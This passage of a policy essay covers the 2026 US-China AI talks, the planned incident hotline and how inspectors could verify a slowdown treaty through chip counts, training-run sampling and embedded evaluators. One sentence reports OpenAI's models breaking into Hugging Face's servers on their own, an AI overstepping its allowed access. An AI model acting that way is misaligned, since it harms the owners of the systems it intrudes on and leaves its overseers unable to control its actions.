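The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

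After the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit overall, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

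Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

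Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but Xinhua's account includes no agreement on AI and nothing like the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned the next day. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

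The two countries also disagree about where to make rules. China's foreign ministry is willing to keep talking to Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), so for now the bilateral dialogue is the only forum both governments accept.

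The year produced a dialogue and a promise of a hotline, but no limit on what either country may build. A hotline could still help prevent retaliation by letting officials explain an incident quickly and believably. If an American model broke into Chinese servers by itself, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. Officials who had never spoken before would find it harder to give a believable explanation, which is a good reason for what *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls "a habit of talking".

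MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go no further than a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would leave out export controls and open-source policy, and would send technical experts along with senior officials because the 2024 talks stalled. The exchange could begin at once because it would involve no promises that either side had to verify, but for the same reason it couldn't slow a race.

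### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow down would have to limit something that inspectors can measure. Chips are the easiest to count, because only a few factories make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors would also have to count hidden chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the US government doesn't know to within a factor of five how much compute smugglers have got past its export controls. China would have similar doubts about secret American sites.

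Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights being trained, and that developers keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips against the records. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to check every chip, but they couldn't catch a run on undeclared chips this way.

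A waiting period would be much harder to verify than a limit on the size of a training run, because the same model on the same chips might be fixing a customer's website or designing its own successor. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to tell the difference, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He notes that Anthropic has begun working with some, and that a White House accord has urged similar steps across the American industry. These evaluators could verify compliance with an American law, but an agreement with China would need evaluators whom both governments trusted. An American laboratory that gave a Chinese inspector an employee's access would risk the theft it was trying to prevent.

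Lifland prefers to cap the compute that developers may use for AI research. Inspectors would then have less need to judge how dangerous each model was, a question on which even experts disagree. They would still have to distinguish research from ordinary business, perhaps by requiring companies to do the two in separate buildings. They could then watch the research buildings closely and check that the others were only serving customers, without seeing the model weights in either.

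Aschenbrenner fears a breakout from any treaty, and whether he is right depends on how long the breakout would take and how quickly inspectors could detect it. Suppose each monthly inspection has a 50% chance of detecting a secret project. If the project needs six months, inspectors have a 98% chance of detecting it in time, which is enough to deter cheating even in the version of the game where racing alone brings dominance. If better AI researchers cut the time needed to two months, the chance falls to 75%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. The same inspectors could therefore enforce an agreement today that they couldn't enforce once AI research was mostly automated.
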